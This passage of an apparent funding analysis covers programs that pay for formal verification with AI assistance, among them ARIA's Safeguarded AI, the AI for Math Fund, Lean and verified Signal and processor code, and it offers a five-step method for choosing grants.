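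The largest program for mathematics is Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, which the trading firm XTX Markets founded with $18 million. In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy announced another $13.5 million, including $10.5 million for a second round of grants, each between $100,000 and $1 million. The fund supports work that could advance the whole field but no single university or company laboratory is likely to undertake. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, separately gave $10 million to the nonprofit that develops Lean and to the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers because volunteers can't keep up with new contributions. The US National Science Foundation supports the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University.

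Signal Shot is a project to verify Signal in Lean. In *Why Lean?*, his slides for the project, de Moura (2026) argues that the mathematical groundwork already exists, since the verifiers can use the same platform as leading mathematicians.

The other is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then audited the proof and flagged 1% of the code for people to look at again. DeepMind is releasing the specifications and proofs so that others can build on them.

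| Program | What it pays for | Resources | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Open-source verification tools and verified security software | £59 million | Money for tools fully committed by May 2026; cybersecurity applications open; ends in 2027 |
| AI for Math Fund | Tools, datasets and research | $31.5 million | 29 first-round projects; second round closed to applications in March 2026 |
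| Lean's nonprofit | Development of Lean | 20 engineers, paid from donations | 29 releases between August 2023 and May 2026 |
| Signal Shot | Verification of Signal in Lean | No public figure | Pre-launch event in April 2026 |
| AlphaProof Code | AI agents that specify and verify compiled programs | DeepMind's own staff and computers | First results in November 2026 |

### Harm that nobody can specify

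Critics of guaranteed safety object that the physical world is too complicated to model. For example, if a main bursts and drains 30 cm from the tank in an hour, the deviation can reach 0.5 × 20 + 30 = 40 cm. The proof is still valid, but its world model doesn't include bursts.

To help with such cases, Ammann proposes a simpler backup controller and a monitor that compares observations with the model. If the level fell faster than the model allows, the monitor would detect it and the backup could close a valve, but the alarm would come too late if the tank had already run low.

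This remedy also requires a model to compare with. Nobody can write down how a city's residents will react to a persuasive message, or list every way a new chemical might injure them. For scientific models of such uncertain systems, Ammann suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. Even with a good model, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. ARIA has funded social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in that decision.

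The objection is much weaker for software. Ammann cites an American military research program in which security experts mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified components, including seL4, withstood them. This shows that formal methods can protect a helicopter's software from intruders, but not that the helicopter will fly safely.

### A checker can train the solver

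A program that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones is also a good source of training rewards. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to find proofs by practicing in Lean. Funding verification may therefore speed up AI progress, even when the funders' reason for supporting it is that they think AI is advancing too fast.

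Dalrymple expects AI companies to train on the ARIA program's tools and examples, which ARIA presents as a benefit. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests. Models that learn to write proofs from this training would also make the tools more useful.

How much these tools would speed up AI progress is uncertain. Lean is already free, so one more library probably adds little to what companies can train on. A funder worried about faster progress could start by helping people understand and question specifications, which provides less of a training signal than a large set of theorems to prove. The same caution applies to security, because attackers can also use proof attempts to find unpatched bugs in software.

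### Whether companies would pay anyway

The case for public money has weakened since 2024. Within three weeks in October and November 2026, companies announced proofs about compiled programs for three kinds of processor. Anthropic and Theorem worked with RISC-V; Chaudhuri and colleagues at DeepMind with AArch64, the type in most phones; and the security companies Zellic and V12 with x86, the type in most servers. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the two companies aim to build a reusable framework for such proofs. All three groups have published at least some of their work.

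A grant to write another processor model from scratch would now be hard to justify. But the existing models don't work together automatically. For example, a fact that Anthropic's project proved in Rocq can't be copied directly into DeepMind's Lean proofs. Companies also have less reason to keep old proofs working after publishing the result. Ammann lists the upkeep of ARIA's own tools after 2027 as an open question, including who will handle documentation, standards and governance.

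Verified software may also go unused. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but few people adopted it. Developers would have to rewrite applications written for OpenSSL to use it. Firefox did adopt code from HACL*, a verified cryptography library, but the code's unfamiliar style was an obstacle.

### Paying for someone to doubt the proof

In October 2025 the companies Succinct Labs and Nethermind announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving cryptographically that someone ran a program correctly. Gunton later wrote on an Ethereum Foundation website that the project had established strong security properties for parts of the system, and also described known limitations and further gaps found only recently. Someone who read only the announcement would have expected the project to prove more than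 it did.

Cheaper proofs will make such announcements more common. When DeepMind's results appeared, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) pointed out that the results covered a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library. A headline that Signal had been verified would omit this limit.

Funders can pay for independent reviews like Gunton's, which few companies will commission about themselves. They can also ask for tests like those DeepMind ran on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. The system identified the faults and could not verify those versions. This is good evidence that the specifications rule out those faults, but not that they rule out unknown ones.

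### Choosing among projects

A funder can assess a proposal in five steps:

1. Name the failure that the project would prevent, and find someone who has agreed to use the result.
2. Count the later projects that could reuse the work, and estimate what each would save.
3. Estimate the chance that someone else would soon build the same thing.
4. Find out whether proofs or specifications are holding up the work.
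5. Set aside money for upkeep.

Steps 2 and 3 give a rough estimate of the grant's expected saving, *ns*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of later projects that would benefit, *s* is the saving for each, and *p* is the chance that someone else would build the tool anyway. If 30 projects would each save £200,000 and *p* is 50%, the expected saving is £3 million. If *p* rises to 80%, as it may have for processor models, the expected saving falls to £1.2 million.

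Step 4 matters because estimates of how much work a proof takes go out of date quickly. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumed that effort grows with the square of a program's length. Based on seL4, which took 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines, that formula gives about 600 person-years for the 55,000 lines of zlib, or 60 if AI makes the work ten times as fast. Yet the project that produced Claude's proof for the Linux kernel's cut-down copy of zlib took a few weeks. If only proofs are missing, a funder may do better to wait until they take less work, but waiting helps much less when the specification is missing, because people still have to decide what the program should do.

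MIT News reports that David Roe and Andrew Sutherland received one of the first AI for Math grants. They plan to connect Mathlib to the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database, a large catalog of objects in number theory.

Mathematicians could reuse the link in many proofs, and building it requires specialists who can match the database's conventions to Mathlib's definitions. Some entries are easy to certify. Lean can confirm that *x* = 2, *y* = 3 is a point on the curve *y*² = *x*³ + 1, because 9 = 8 + 1. Other entries need a much fuller proof, such as the claim that this curve has only five points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The project is a good choice for a mathematics fund, but probably not for a funder trying to prevent accidents or attacks, since wrong entries would cause few disasters.

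**Verified defenses for critical systems.** ARIA's cybersecurity call offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build verified security software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that teams must state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break each system. One candidate is Dalrymple's idea of a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which now use the internet for signals that once traveled on dedicated wires.

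Such a firewall would prevent more serious harm than the database link would, and many operators could use the same design. The difficult part is getting the specification right. A proof that the firewall allows only messages on an approved list is of little use if the list includes a command that opens the wrong valve. Operators of critical systems are also slow to install new software.

The funder should therefore require a named water or power company to help write the firewall's specification and try the finished firewall. Ammann allows teams working on applications to keep some parts private, which would limit reuse. A grant should therefore require them to publish at least the specification. Under these conditions, the firewall is the better choice for reducing risk. Most of the money should go to the specification, the attack tests and several years of upkeep.
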